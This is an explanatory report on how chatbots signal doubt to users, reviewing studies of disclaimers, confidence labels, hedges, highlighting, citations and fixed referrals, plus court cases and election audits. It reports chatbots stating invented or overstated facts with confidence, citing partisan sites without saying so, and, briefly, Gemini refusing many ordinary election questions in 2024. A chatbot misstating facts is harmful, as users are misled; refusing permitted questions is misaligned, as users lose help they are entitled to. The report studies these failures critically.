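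The evidence is weaker still for members of the public. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 short chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50 to 89 percent for replies with a disclaimer and from 41 to about 88 percent for those without one.

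These ranges can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer, because the replies also differed in accuracy, tone and subject. The disclaimers varied too, from a statement that the chatbot cannot diagnose to a request to consult a healthcare provider. The content of the advice seems to have mattered more. One reply told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion, and nearly 89 percent wanted a second opinion. Only 50 percent wanted a second opinion after an accurate reply about a rash, which also had a disclaimer.

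Participants were less reliable when the error was harder to see. Between 11 and 36 percent agreed that the inaccurate replies were accurate, and the highest figure was for a reply that put a headache with visual disturbance down to eye strain or dehydration. (The researchers, not clinicians, decided which replies counted as accurate.)

Chatbots have largely stopped adding medical disclaimers to the text of their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released from 2022 to 2025 500 medical questions, repeating each question three times. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace medical advice. The average share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3 percent for the one 2022 model to 12.4 percent in 2023, 7.5 percent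 in 2024 and 0.97 percent in 2025.

The disclaimer rate also fell for answers about medical images, though it is unclear by how much. Sharma and colleagues report an average of 1.05 percent for 2025, but they also report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from that year, included disclaimers in 26 to 69 percent of its answers, depending on the type of image. If the average is a simple one across models, these figures cannot both be right.

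The decline may be less alarming than it looks. The count excluded advice to see a doctor, which is arguably more useful than a statement that the chatbot isn't a doctor. The researchers also used the models through a programming interface, which would not show a fixed notice from the chatbot's website. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the figures don't describe today's chatbots.

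Even when disclaimers were common, they were poorly distributed. The 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included one in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3 percent of those about medicines and their interactions, where a wrong answer about whether magnesium is safe with a prescription drug could do real harm. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting them is a better idea than putting them everywhere, since a disclaimer on every answer would also fail to distinguish the dangerous ones.

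### Telling people to be skeptical

A notice may fail because it is too brief or too easy to overlook. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tried a more direct instruction in four experiments with 131 people. Participants sorted images into two categories, alone in one session and with advice from a pretend AI in another. The images were either geometric shapes or pictures that might be real or AI-generated. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90 percent, fell in steps to 45 percent, and then recovered.

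All participants were told that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. One group was also told to stay cautious, use their intuition and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This group accepted 44 percent of the wrong advice and 85 percent of the right advice, compared with 46 percent and 86 percent in the other group.

The researchers also measured how well people told the two categories apart, adjusting for each person's performance without advice. Wrong advice hurt both groups about equally, but right advice helped the cautious group slightly less. Only one of the four experiments suggested that the instruction helped, and overall the instruction may have done a little harm. Any message that raises doubt about all advice equally carries this risk, because most advice from a good system is right.

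People noticed when the advice got worse. Their stated trust fell and stayed lower after the advice recovered, but their performance with it returned to its earlier level. A survey of trust alone would have suggested a lasting change in how they used the system.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, report the best result for a general warning. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw a persistent disclaimer encouraging them to verify the advice.

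On the logic questions, the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, meaning that people became better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, but it did not do so on the jars. A plausible reason is that a doubtful reader can work through a logic argument again but can check little more in a photograph of beans. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that a search engine could not solve, so people were not checking the advice against another source. The disclaimer may also have helped because it stayed on the screen. Peters and Scharlau suggest this explanation for a different study, in which a continuously displayed disclaimer reduced over-reliance.

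Warnings can fail even when users are very unlikely to miss them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* describes an experiment in which 669 writers edited a paragraph that an AI had written for them. Some had to click to acknowledge a pop-up before editing and again before choosing between the AI's version and their own. The pop-up warned, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Without a pop-up, 23.1 percent edited the AI's text and 57.8 percent preferred it to their own, and no version of the pop-up reliably changed either figure.

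A disclaimer may even reassure some people. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) found that some respondents took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits, though the survey had only 52 participants.

### Telling people where a system fails

A developer who knows a system's weak points can warn users about them specifically. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* with 225 people, who tried to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. For each task, one group worked alone and another had advice from an AI described as 90 percent accurate. A third group had the same advice plus a message, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", on the 10 of 30 items where the AI did badly.

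The messages helped most with identifying two similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they followed its mistakes. Those who also saw the messages did not do worse. With the hotel reviews, the messages did not improve accuracy on the reviews they appeared with. Someone who learns that the AI is usually wrong about short reviews still has to judge whether a particular one is fake, and most people are bad at that.

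Overall, the group with messages was significantly more accurate than people working alone on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images. It was never significantly more accurate overall than the group given only the AI's advice. Each group had only about 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The groups with and without messages rated their trust in the AI similarly, even where their behaviour differed. By contrast, Spearing and colleagues' explanation changed trust but not reliance.

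In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues overstate this study's results by saying that the descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance across all three tasks. They make a reasonable broader argument that a general warning neither directs attention to the riskiest content nor makes checking easier, and they rate its effects as the weakest and most mixed of the methods they reviewed.

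That rating rests on little evidence. The review's table lists 18 studies, covering tasks such as product search, medical questions, quizzes and writing, but only three tested a general warning (Spearing et al., Kıyak et al. and Bo et al.). The reviewers classified all 18 as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. Researchers therefore usually can't tell at which step a warning failed, because the reliance score could be the same whichever step it was.

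No study in the review compared a risky kind of content with a safer one, so it is also unknown whether people become more careful unprompted when the topic changes from recipes to medicines. Few of the studies examined real-world use. Blanchard and colleagues add that companies often advertise their assistants as reliable, which may undo any skepticism the notice creates.

### Accuracy notices in court and in law

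A notice can matter legally even if users ignore it. The best-known case on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a British Columbia tribunal in February 2024. As PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot said he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the claim.

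Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable, even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on its website. The decision did not depend on an accuracy notice, but a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes seems unlikely to have protected the airline when the correct policy on the same website did not.

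Warnings about errors helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that the accusation was false and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI for libel. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen the warnings, would not have taken the output as fact. It also found neither the fault that libel law requires nor any damages.

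The two decisions are compatible. Moffatt believed a company's statement about its own fares and lost money, while the journalist in *Walters* was a professional who checked the answer and was not deceived. *Walters* therefore offers little guidance on cases where a user sees the same notice, believes the answer and is harmed. Neither decision binds other courts.

Courts have been less forgiving of professionals who use chatbots. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that had listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Judges in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing invented citations. They treated the error as the lawyer's failure to verify, which the general possibility of chatbot mistakes did not excuse.

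New York legislators introduced a bill in 2025 that would require generative AI systems to display a conspicuous notice that their output may be inaccurate. Laws more commonly require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count 12 American states with laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. All 12 require this disclosure. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

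Telling people that they are talking to an AI is useful for someone who might mistake a companion chatbot for a person, but it does little to protect against false claims. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98 percent of participants who saw no AI label knew that they were talking to a chatbot, compared with 99 percent of those who saw one. The magnesium user can know that the reply came from a machine and still believe in the Danish trial.

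In the same experiment, 29.5 percent of the participants who saw no AI label reported having seen one, so testing notices by asking people whether they remember them may be unreliable.

### Why keep the notice

The case for keeping general warnings is that they are easy to add and the experiments can't rule out a small benefit. Suppose a warning leads one reader in 500 to check an answer they would otherwise have accepted. A trial with 100 people in each group would almost certainly miss this effect, but across ten million health questions it would mean 20,000 extra checks. Bo and colleagues' result on the logic questions suggests that the benefit is sometimes larger, at least when people can test an answer themselves.

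A fixed notice also covers errors that a detector misses. If the detector passes a third of unsupported claims, a reply without flags can look verified, and the notice at least warns users that its claims may not be. New users have some right to know this whether or not it changes what they do.

The main argument against the notice is that a company may treat it as a substitute for better safeguards. This justifies judging a chatbot on its other safeguards, but it doesn't justify removing the notice. A stronger worry is that people who learn to ignore one warning will ignore others. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the notice small and making flags on particular claims look different from it.

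Developers could also make the notice more specific. If a chatbot now tends to exaggerate real studies more than it invents them, as Illingworth observed, the notice could read "This assistant sometimes overstates what studies found". Developers should test this wording first, since the woodpecker result came from classifying pictures, and they would need to update it as the model's faults changed. But a reader of the magnesium reply would at least have a reason to check the sentence about the trial first.

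## Marking doubt on a particular answer, claim or word

A developer who wants to flag the sentence about the Danish trial must choose what the flag looks like, how much text it covers and whether users see it without asking.

### Words, labels, percentages and colour

A flag can be a phrase in the reply, a label such as "low confidence", a percentage or a colour. Phrases fit most naturally into a conversation, but small changes in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92 percent with "I'm quite sure it's", though many writers would use the last two interchangeably.

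A flag can cover the whole answer, one claim or reasoning step, or a single word. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 12 daily users of language models to highlight anything doubtful in long replies, and they marked single dates, whole sentences and entire passages. They also noticed conflicts between sentences, such as a reply that dated the first observation of an object to 1054 and its first detection to 1968. Shading only one of those dates would not show readers that the two conflict. Exact names and numbers often made these participants suspicious, so the 31 percent figure may be less convincing to someone checking for errors than to someone who just wants help sleeping.

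Most of the 12 wanted to see the most doubtful parts first, with details available on a click. Hiding the flag until the user asks is riskier, because a user who has no doubts will never ask. A sensible compromise is to always show the flag and give the explanation on request, though none of the experiments below tests that choice by itself.

The magnesium reply could carry its doubt in any of these forms. The simplest version leaves the text alone and adds a line at the end:

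> Confidence in this answer: low (30%)

This gives the sentence about leafy greens the same score as the one about the trial. A second version puts the doubt into words, next to the claim:

> Your body needs magnesium, and nuts, seeds and leafy greens are good sources. I'm not sure about this, but I recall a 2021 Danish trial in which 300 mg a night cut the time people took to fall asleep by 31 percent. I searched two trial registers and could not find the trial. Nobody can tell you whether magnesium will help you, or how soon.

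A cautious developer might delete the trial altogether, which is reasonable when the search was thorough. The third version highlights the words to which the model gave low probabilities, shown here in bold:

> Your body needs magnesium. Nuts, seeds and leafy greens are good sources. A **2021 Danish** trial of **212** adults found that **300** mg a night cut the time they took to fall asleep by **31** percent. Magnesium works by bringing the nervous system back into balance. If you take it every evening, you will sleep better within a week.

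The user now knows which details are doubtful, but could easily conclude that the trial is real and only its numbers are uncertain. The promise about next week has no mark because its words are easy to predict.

### What people take a confidence label to mean

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews, a survey and a large experiment. All eight interviewees, Americans aged 16 to 29, wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure such as 85 percent would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as how much of the answer came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

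One participant assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to. A label meant to tell people when to check could therefore discourage them from checking. The interviewees were fairly relaxed about a low-confidence answer that turned out to be right. They minded more when a high-confidence answer was wrong, and one said this would probably make them stop using AI.

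The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Nearly 95 percent said they checked its answers some of the time, while 39 people never did and 14 always did. They most often checked by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common methods. Even so, 79 percent thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59 percent for everyday questions such as recipes.

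In the experiment, 5,151 American adults each looked at one screenshot of a question and an answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw no mark and some saw only source icons. The rest saw a mark of high or low confidence, which was a text label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble, or a sentence with source icons. Everyone rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

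On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost the same amount (3.77 against 3.62). Confidence had about the same effect on ratings of right and wrong answers, so a high-confidence label made wrong answers look slightly more accurate too.

No form was clearly the best. Before people learned the truth, text labels earned the most trust and percentages the least, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. These differences were small, and ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no mark.

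Warren and colleagues assigned confidence independently of correctness, so the high-confidence label appeared on both right and wrong answers. This isolates the effect of the label, but it also means the labels contained no information about which answers to believe, so the experiment could not have found an improvement in discernment. Each participant saw only one answer, so they could not learn whether the labels were worth heeding.

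A rough calculation suggests what better labels might do. Without informative labels, the gap between right and wrong answers is about 0.15 points. If every right answer had a high-confidence label, every wrong one had a low-confidence label, and the label's effect stayed at 0.15, the gap would double to 0.30. If the high label appeared on 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, the gap would be

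$$0.15 + (0.8 - 0.2) \times 0.15 = 0.24$$

Both improvements are small on a five-point scale. The effect might grow if people learned from experience that the labels were accurate, but that can't be tested with a single screenshot.

Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of mark no longer affected their trust. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence labels and by 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues conclude that users punish confident errors and that labels should err on the side of caution. They may well be right, but part of the larger fall could reflect a higher starting point, since high-confidence labels tended to raise initial ratings. They also suggest that confidence labels work less well on medical questions, but their test of perceived accuracy found no significant difference of that kind.

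Participants could not click on anything and had no decision to make, so the experiment measured what they believed and felt about an answer. It did not test whether a label would have made them check it.

### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In one of these groups, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In another, half began with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

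| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear" produced smaller changes that were not significant. However, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so it is too early to say that first-person hedges work better.

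The hedges reduced participants' reliance on the AI mainly when its answers were wrong. Half of the AI's answers were right, so if agreement had fallen equally on right and wrong answers, participants' accuracy would not have changed. Instead, it rose by nine points. A further analysis by Kim and colleagues also attributed the gain to less reliance on wrong answers, although participants who saw the hedges still accepted some wrong answers.

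This is surprising, because Kim and colleagues also placed the hedges without regard to correctness, so people could not have used them to identify wrong answers. The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. People in the first-person group answered correctly 75.7 percent of the time when the AI hedged and 73.6 percent when it did not, both well above the 63.9 percent in the group without hedges. (The comparison is approximate because the figures come from different statistical models.) Hedges did affect where people looked for information. The first-person group reported doing their own web searches on 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of the others.

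The benefit of hedges depended on how often the AI was wrong. Hedges only brought people's accuracy back to about that of the group without AI, who drew on their own searches for 93 percent of their answers. With an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, the same extra caution would mostly go into checking correct answers. First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

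### Colour on numbers and on words

Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, found a larger benefit from colour. They had 120 people use a search tool built on GPT-3 to find which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. One group saw measurements in red when the model had given them a probability of 50 percent or less, a second group also saw the other measurements in green, and a third saw no colours.

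All three groups did about equally well on two routine comparisons, where the tool was usually right. In the third comparison, the first search often returned a wrong measurement, which was marked in red for the two groups that saw colours. Only 26 percent of people without colours chose the right car, compared with 53 percent of those who saw red alone and 58 percent of those who saw red and green.

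The colours made people rely less on wrong answers, with little change on right ones. Among people who put the whole question into their first search, 15 of 31 who saw colours asked a useful follow-up question on the third comparison, where the tool was wrong, compared with 5 of 24 on the second, where it was right. Without colours, 2 of 19 did so each time. Ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly between people who saw colours and those who did not.

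The test conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers arranged for the errors to come with low confidence and gave the model correct measurements for any later search. A real chatbot may state a wrong figure with high confidence, or repeat it when the user asks again.

Bo and colleagues had less success with colour in the experiment that also tested a disclaimer. They highlighted words in red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37 percent, and in pink if the probability was between about 37 and 61 percent. On the logic questions, highlighting made people better at rejecting bad advice. They also followed good advice somewhat less often, but not significantly so. On the bean-jar task, people who saw highlights were significantly less likely to adopt good advice in full. Highlighting did not significantly improve the balance between following good advice and rejecting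 bad advice on either task.

Another version withheld the AI's final answer and gave only the reasoning or calculations behind it. This helped people reject bad advice on both tasks, but it took them longer, and on the jar task it also made them ignore more good advice.

The difference between the two colour experiments probably comes from what people could do next. Shoppers who saw a cargo measurement in red could tell exactly what to search for, but people who saw a red word in a logical argument couldn't tell from the colour what was wrong with the argument, and searching the web would not have helped.

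### The whole answer, a step or a word

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared ways of marking uncertainty at different levels of detail in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. One group saw no marks. Another saw a single score under each answer, such as "Uncertainty: 42%". A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score on each step. The fourth saw red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain. Everyone could open the links in the answers or search the web.

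| Marks | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Opened a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 56% | 34% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Steps | 82% | 52% | 32% | 25% |
| Words | 89% | 57% | no significant change | no significant change |

Word marks raised overall agreement from 67 to 73 percent, with about the same rise on right and wrong answers. However, a separate set of estimates in the paper shows a larger rise on wrong answers, from 47 to 58 percent. None of the marks significantly changed how many questions people got right.

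Less checking probably doesn't explain why marks that express doubt made people agree more, because people with word marks opened links and searched about as often as those without. Some participants called the shading "visual noise", but ignoring it would not have changed how much they agreed.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word marks reassure people, presumably because most of the text is unshaded and looks safe by comparison. *HoT* (2025) offers some support for the broader idea that any highlighting may make an answer look carefully prepared. In its experiment, 63 students checked AI answers with or without highlights on the facts that the reasoning used. With highlights, which did not express doubt, they were about 15 seconds faster and more likely to accept the answer. Neither experiment had a group with randomly placed marks, which would have tested the broader idea.

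Alternatively, the shading may have been in the wrong places, since a word's probability depends on phrasing as well as truth. One wrong answer called deep vein thrombosis a common side effect of Ocella, a contraceptive pill. The error is the word "common", to which a model may assign a high probability. Shading that misses such words would not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which fits the similar rise on both. The result may also be partly chance, because it only just reached significance and the study compared many outcomes.

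People with step marks checked fewer answers, but the searches they skipped were mostly unnecessary. They searched on 34 percent of the wrong answers and only 16 percent of the right ones. People without marks searched on 34 percent of all answers, with no significant difference between right and wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues think that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside sources, and one participant said they did not check because the tool summarised all the key information. Both groups accepted wrong answers at the same rate, so step marks may have saved effort without making anyone's decisions worse, though that rate was about half.

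Villavicencio and colleagues offer overconfident scores as one explanation for why accuracy didn't improve. That explanation doesn't fit the whole-answer scores very well. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 42, 55, 75 and 87 percent, while three of the right ones had 7, 21 and 52 percent. A person who rejected every answer with a score above 50 percent would have judged five of these seven correctly, or 71 percent. The people who saw the scores got 62 percent of all eight questions right.

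Participants had useful information but apparently did not use it well. Some did not understand where the numbers came from. Others may have read them backwards, since a score of 87 percent usually means something is good. Labeling the same score "Confidence: 13%" would be safer.

The study can't show how much text each mark should cover. The word marks used the model's word probabilities, while the other two used the uncertainty the model stated when asked. Each type of mark also had a different visual design. Any of these differences could account for the results.

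### Fewer flags, with reasons

After their interviews, Mei and colleagues built a system that ranks the doubtful parts of a reply, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. They compared it with plain labels that rated the support for every sentence as low, medium or high. The same statistical model produced the scores behind the labels and most of the ranked flags, so the comparison is mainly between ways of presenting doubt.

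Eighteen people used both versions. They imagined preparing background material for a teammate and could make only five checks on each long reply. With ranked flags, they used an average of 0.13 of the five checks on correct statements, compared with 1.75 with sentence labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged 72.5 percent of the checked statements correctly with ranked flags and 62.5 percent with labels, but this difference could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

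The explanations seem to have helped by giving people something specific to check. One participant said a note suggesting the reply might have confused a location was enough to show that the sentence needed checking. Ten said the system helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a webpage. Participants still used their own judgment, following the main recommended action in 43 of 90 checks. Eight complained that the explanations were too long or repetitive.

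The study did not measure reliance on right and wrong statements separately. The wasted checks show that people doubted fewer correct statements, but some also paid less attention to anything unflagged. One person said of an error in an unflagged sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Mei and colleagues also excluded nearly error-free replies, in which more of the top-ranked flags would have been false alarms.

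### When marking claims has helped

Flags have worked best when users could act on the doubt immediately. The car shoppers could check with one more search, and the people answering medical questions could look elsewhere. In both cases, reliance decreased mainly for wrong answers. People who cannot check a flagged answer can only believe it a little less, whether or not it is right, as the screenshots and the logic questions showed. A flag on the Danish trial should therefore come with a link to a trial register.

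The chatbot also has to express doubt about errors much more often than about correct claims, unless it is so unreliable that general caution helps. The car experiment was designed to ensure this. On a real chatbot it depends on the detector, and a developer should measure agreement with right and wrong answers separately before releasing any flag. Word marks made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, which average agreement would have hidden.

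Flagging a whole claim and giving a short reason is a better starting point than shading scattered words. The user can then see what to search for, and the flag can cover doubts that aren't about any single word, such as whether the Danish trial took place. The interface should also show which claims the system has not checked, such as the promise of better sleep within a week.

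## Pointing users to sources, and what users do with them

A flag casting doubt on the Danish trial is more useful to the magnesium user if it comes with a place to check. Chatbots already add links to many of their replies, but some links require more work from users than others, and users open few of them.

### From a named authority to a quoted passage

The table shows what different kinds of referral would look like for the magnesium user.

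| Form of referral | Example | Work left for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Authority named without a link | "Research shows that magnesium shortens the time to fall asleep" | Work out which research, then find it |
| Link to a home page | The NIH's home page | Search the site |
| Link to the exact page | NCCIH's page on magnesium | Find the relevant lines |
| Quoted passage with a link | NCCIH's lines on sleep disorders, shown under the claim | Read them, and open the page if the context matters |
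| Fixed referral | "Ask a pharmacist before taking magnesium with other medicines" | Contact a pharmacist |

Naming an authority without linking to a source can make a claim sound checked when it is no easier to check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) measured how common this is, using conversations from 2023 to 2025 that users had shared publicly or volunteered for research. Of the 368,644 replies that contained something checkable and got a response from the user, 31.9 percent invoked an outside authority, such as experts or an official report. Only 1.33 percent gave a web address, or 1.46 percent counting hyperlinks and saved source lists.

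The true gap is probably smaller. The software searched for set phrases, and in a small check only about two thirds of its matches invoked an authority. That would lower the 31.9 percent figure to about 21 percent, though nobody knows how many cases the software missed. The saved conversations had also lost some links. Only 0.5 percent of the saved replies from Perplexity, a search tool known for citing its sources, contain a web address, and 39.8 percent of its replies that seemed to cite something had no source left in the record. Even so, invoking an authority and giving an address were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so a phrase like "according to official guidance" is no sign that a link will follow.

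Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, compared how nine chatbots displayed references in July 2025. All nine put them inside the text, and six also used a sidebar, five a footer and two a header. Eight showed clickable addresses, and seven offered a preview when the user hovered over a reference. One design that Warren and colleagues showed their interviewees goes further by opening a panel with an excerpt from the cited page and its exact address.

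A quoted passage saves the user the most work, but a language model can misquote a page or invent the quotation. The software should therefore copy the passage directly from the page. It should also include the surrounding sentences, since a claim about falling asleep faster means something different when followed by a statement that the evidence is insufficient.

### Who decides which sources are reputable

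When a chatbot searches the web, a search engine proposes pages and the model chooses among them. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) examined which of the proposed pages two versions of ChatGPT cited. A page's publication date, which like its search position doesn't measure reliability, predicted citation no better than chance. Position predicted it only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.56 for the older version and 0.62 for the newer one, and both versions cited about a fifth of the pages ranked below fifteenth.

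Chatbots also differ in the kinds of site they cite. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected answers to questions about brands and found that 64 percent of ChatGPT's citations went to the companies' own websites, compared with 17 percent of Gemini's. Gemini cited third parties more often, including Reddit, which received 13 percent of its citations. Neither kind of source suits every claim. A supplement maker's website is the best source for how much magnesium its tablets contain, but a poor one for whether they improve sleep.

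Ouyang and Narechania scored 1,517 chatbot references using CRAAP, a checklist for judging sources by currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Each criterion was scored from 1 to 4. ChatGPT and Claude did best, at 15.48 out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS did worst, at 11.65. Qwen's references had the second-highest average for authority (3.22) but the lowest for relevance (2.03), while Mistral's had the lowest for authority (2.36) and the second-highest for relevance (3.48). A chatbot restricted to a list of authoritative websites could therefore send people to pages that don't answer their question. These scores are rough, because one researcher assigned them and a second only reviewed them.

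A developer can also adopt a list published by a government or a private company. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) uses the European Union's sanctions list as its standard. NewsGuard, a private company, rates news sites on criteria such as whether they correct their errors and disclose who owns them.

In September 2026, two NewsGuard analysts reported in Politico's magazine on how chatbots handled the US midterm campaign. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) reproduces their main results. NewsGuard chose 12 "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local news, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. It asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues these sites had recently covered. The chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2 percent of 168 responses, and only one response mentioned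 that the source was partisan.

The 48.2 percent figure doesn't apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard based its questions on the sites' own stories. When few other outlets have covered a local candidate, a search tool has little else to cite. The ranking of the chatbots is also uncertain, because each answered only 24 questions. ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 17 responses (70.8 percent), and Grok least often, in 7 (29.2 percent). The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, though the analysts thought this might just be because the left-leaning sites publish much more. The missing labels are the clearest failure, but they should be fairly easy to fix, since a chatbot that has to use a partisan site can say who runs it.

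NewsGuard's judgments about which sites are partisan also shaped the result. In a letter to technology companies in November 2024, Brendan Carr of the US Federal Communications Commission accused NewsGuard of taking part in censorship, and other American conservatives have called its ratings biased against right-leaning outlets. NewsGuard denies this and points to its published criteria. Any list of approved sites can also mislead because it rates whole sites. A careful newspaper sometimes gets a figure wrong, and a partisan site can report basic facts correctly. New and small outlets may go unrated for years.

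The choice of criteria can change the headline result of an audit. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or source selection in 90 percent of their answers about elections. Nearly 36 percent of the answers contained a factual error, so more than half failed only for bias or their choice of sources. One of the experts who worked with Forum AI, the company behind the study, writes in a newsletter that citing a foreign state-controlled outlet counted as a flaw (anchorchange, in *Voters are using AI to fact-check*). An answer with no factual errors could therefore fail because of one link.

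A chatbot that cites sources has to select them somehow, so these objections are reasons to be open about a list rather than to do without one. A developer could publish its criteria, set them separately for different kinds of claim, and show users why a source appears. For the magnesium user, a label such as "government health agency, no products to sell" would be more useful than a score out of 100.

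### Fixed referrals for elections and health

For some questions, a developer can choose the source in advance. When people asked ChatGPT how to vote during the 2024 US election, it referred them to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members oversee elections in most states. This works even when the model doesn't know the answer or the search results are poor. It suits questions about registration deadlines and polling places, which vary by state but have one official answer.

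Official pages remain useful even as chatbots improve. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* found in August 2026 that chatbots avoided some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still gave voters less complete information than state and local sources did.

However, a fixed referral can't answer the kind of question NewsGuard asked. No election office publishes a page on whether a candidate's housing policy would work. For such questions, the chatbot has to choose among news outlets, and it should preferably cite several with different owners. Refusing to answer spares the developer this problem but leaves all the work to the user. In 2024, Google's Gemini refused to answer many election questions and suggested a web search instead.

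In health, fixed referrals include crisis lines, poison centres and pharmacists. The referral has to fit the user's country, because an American helpline number is no use to someone in Leeds. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes get such regional details wrong, so developers shouldn't leave the choice of number to the model. The referral also has to fit the claim, because a referral attached to every health answer would become another general warning. For example, a pharmacist can say whether magnesium is safe with a particular prescription, but users don't need one to confirm that nuts contain magnesium.

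### Measuring whether the cited page supports the claim

Researchers describe citation support with two fractions:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all claims that need support}}$$

Suppose the magnesium reply cites the NIH fact sheet for each of its three claims about food and for the 31 percent figure, but cites nothing for the promise about next week. The fact sheet supports the food claims but not the 31 percent figure. Precision is therefore 75 percent, because three of the four citations support their claims, and recall is 60 percent, because only three of the five claims have a supporting citation.

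Deleting the bad citation would raise precision to 100 percent, but the reply would still contain the invented trial. Replacing it with a supplement shop's page that repeats the 31 percent figure would also raise precision to 100 percent, and recall to 80 percent, but the claim would still be false. Auditors therefore have to judge whether each source is reliable as well as whether it supports the claim.

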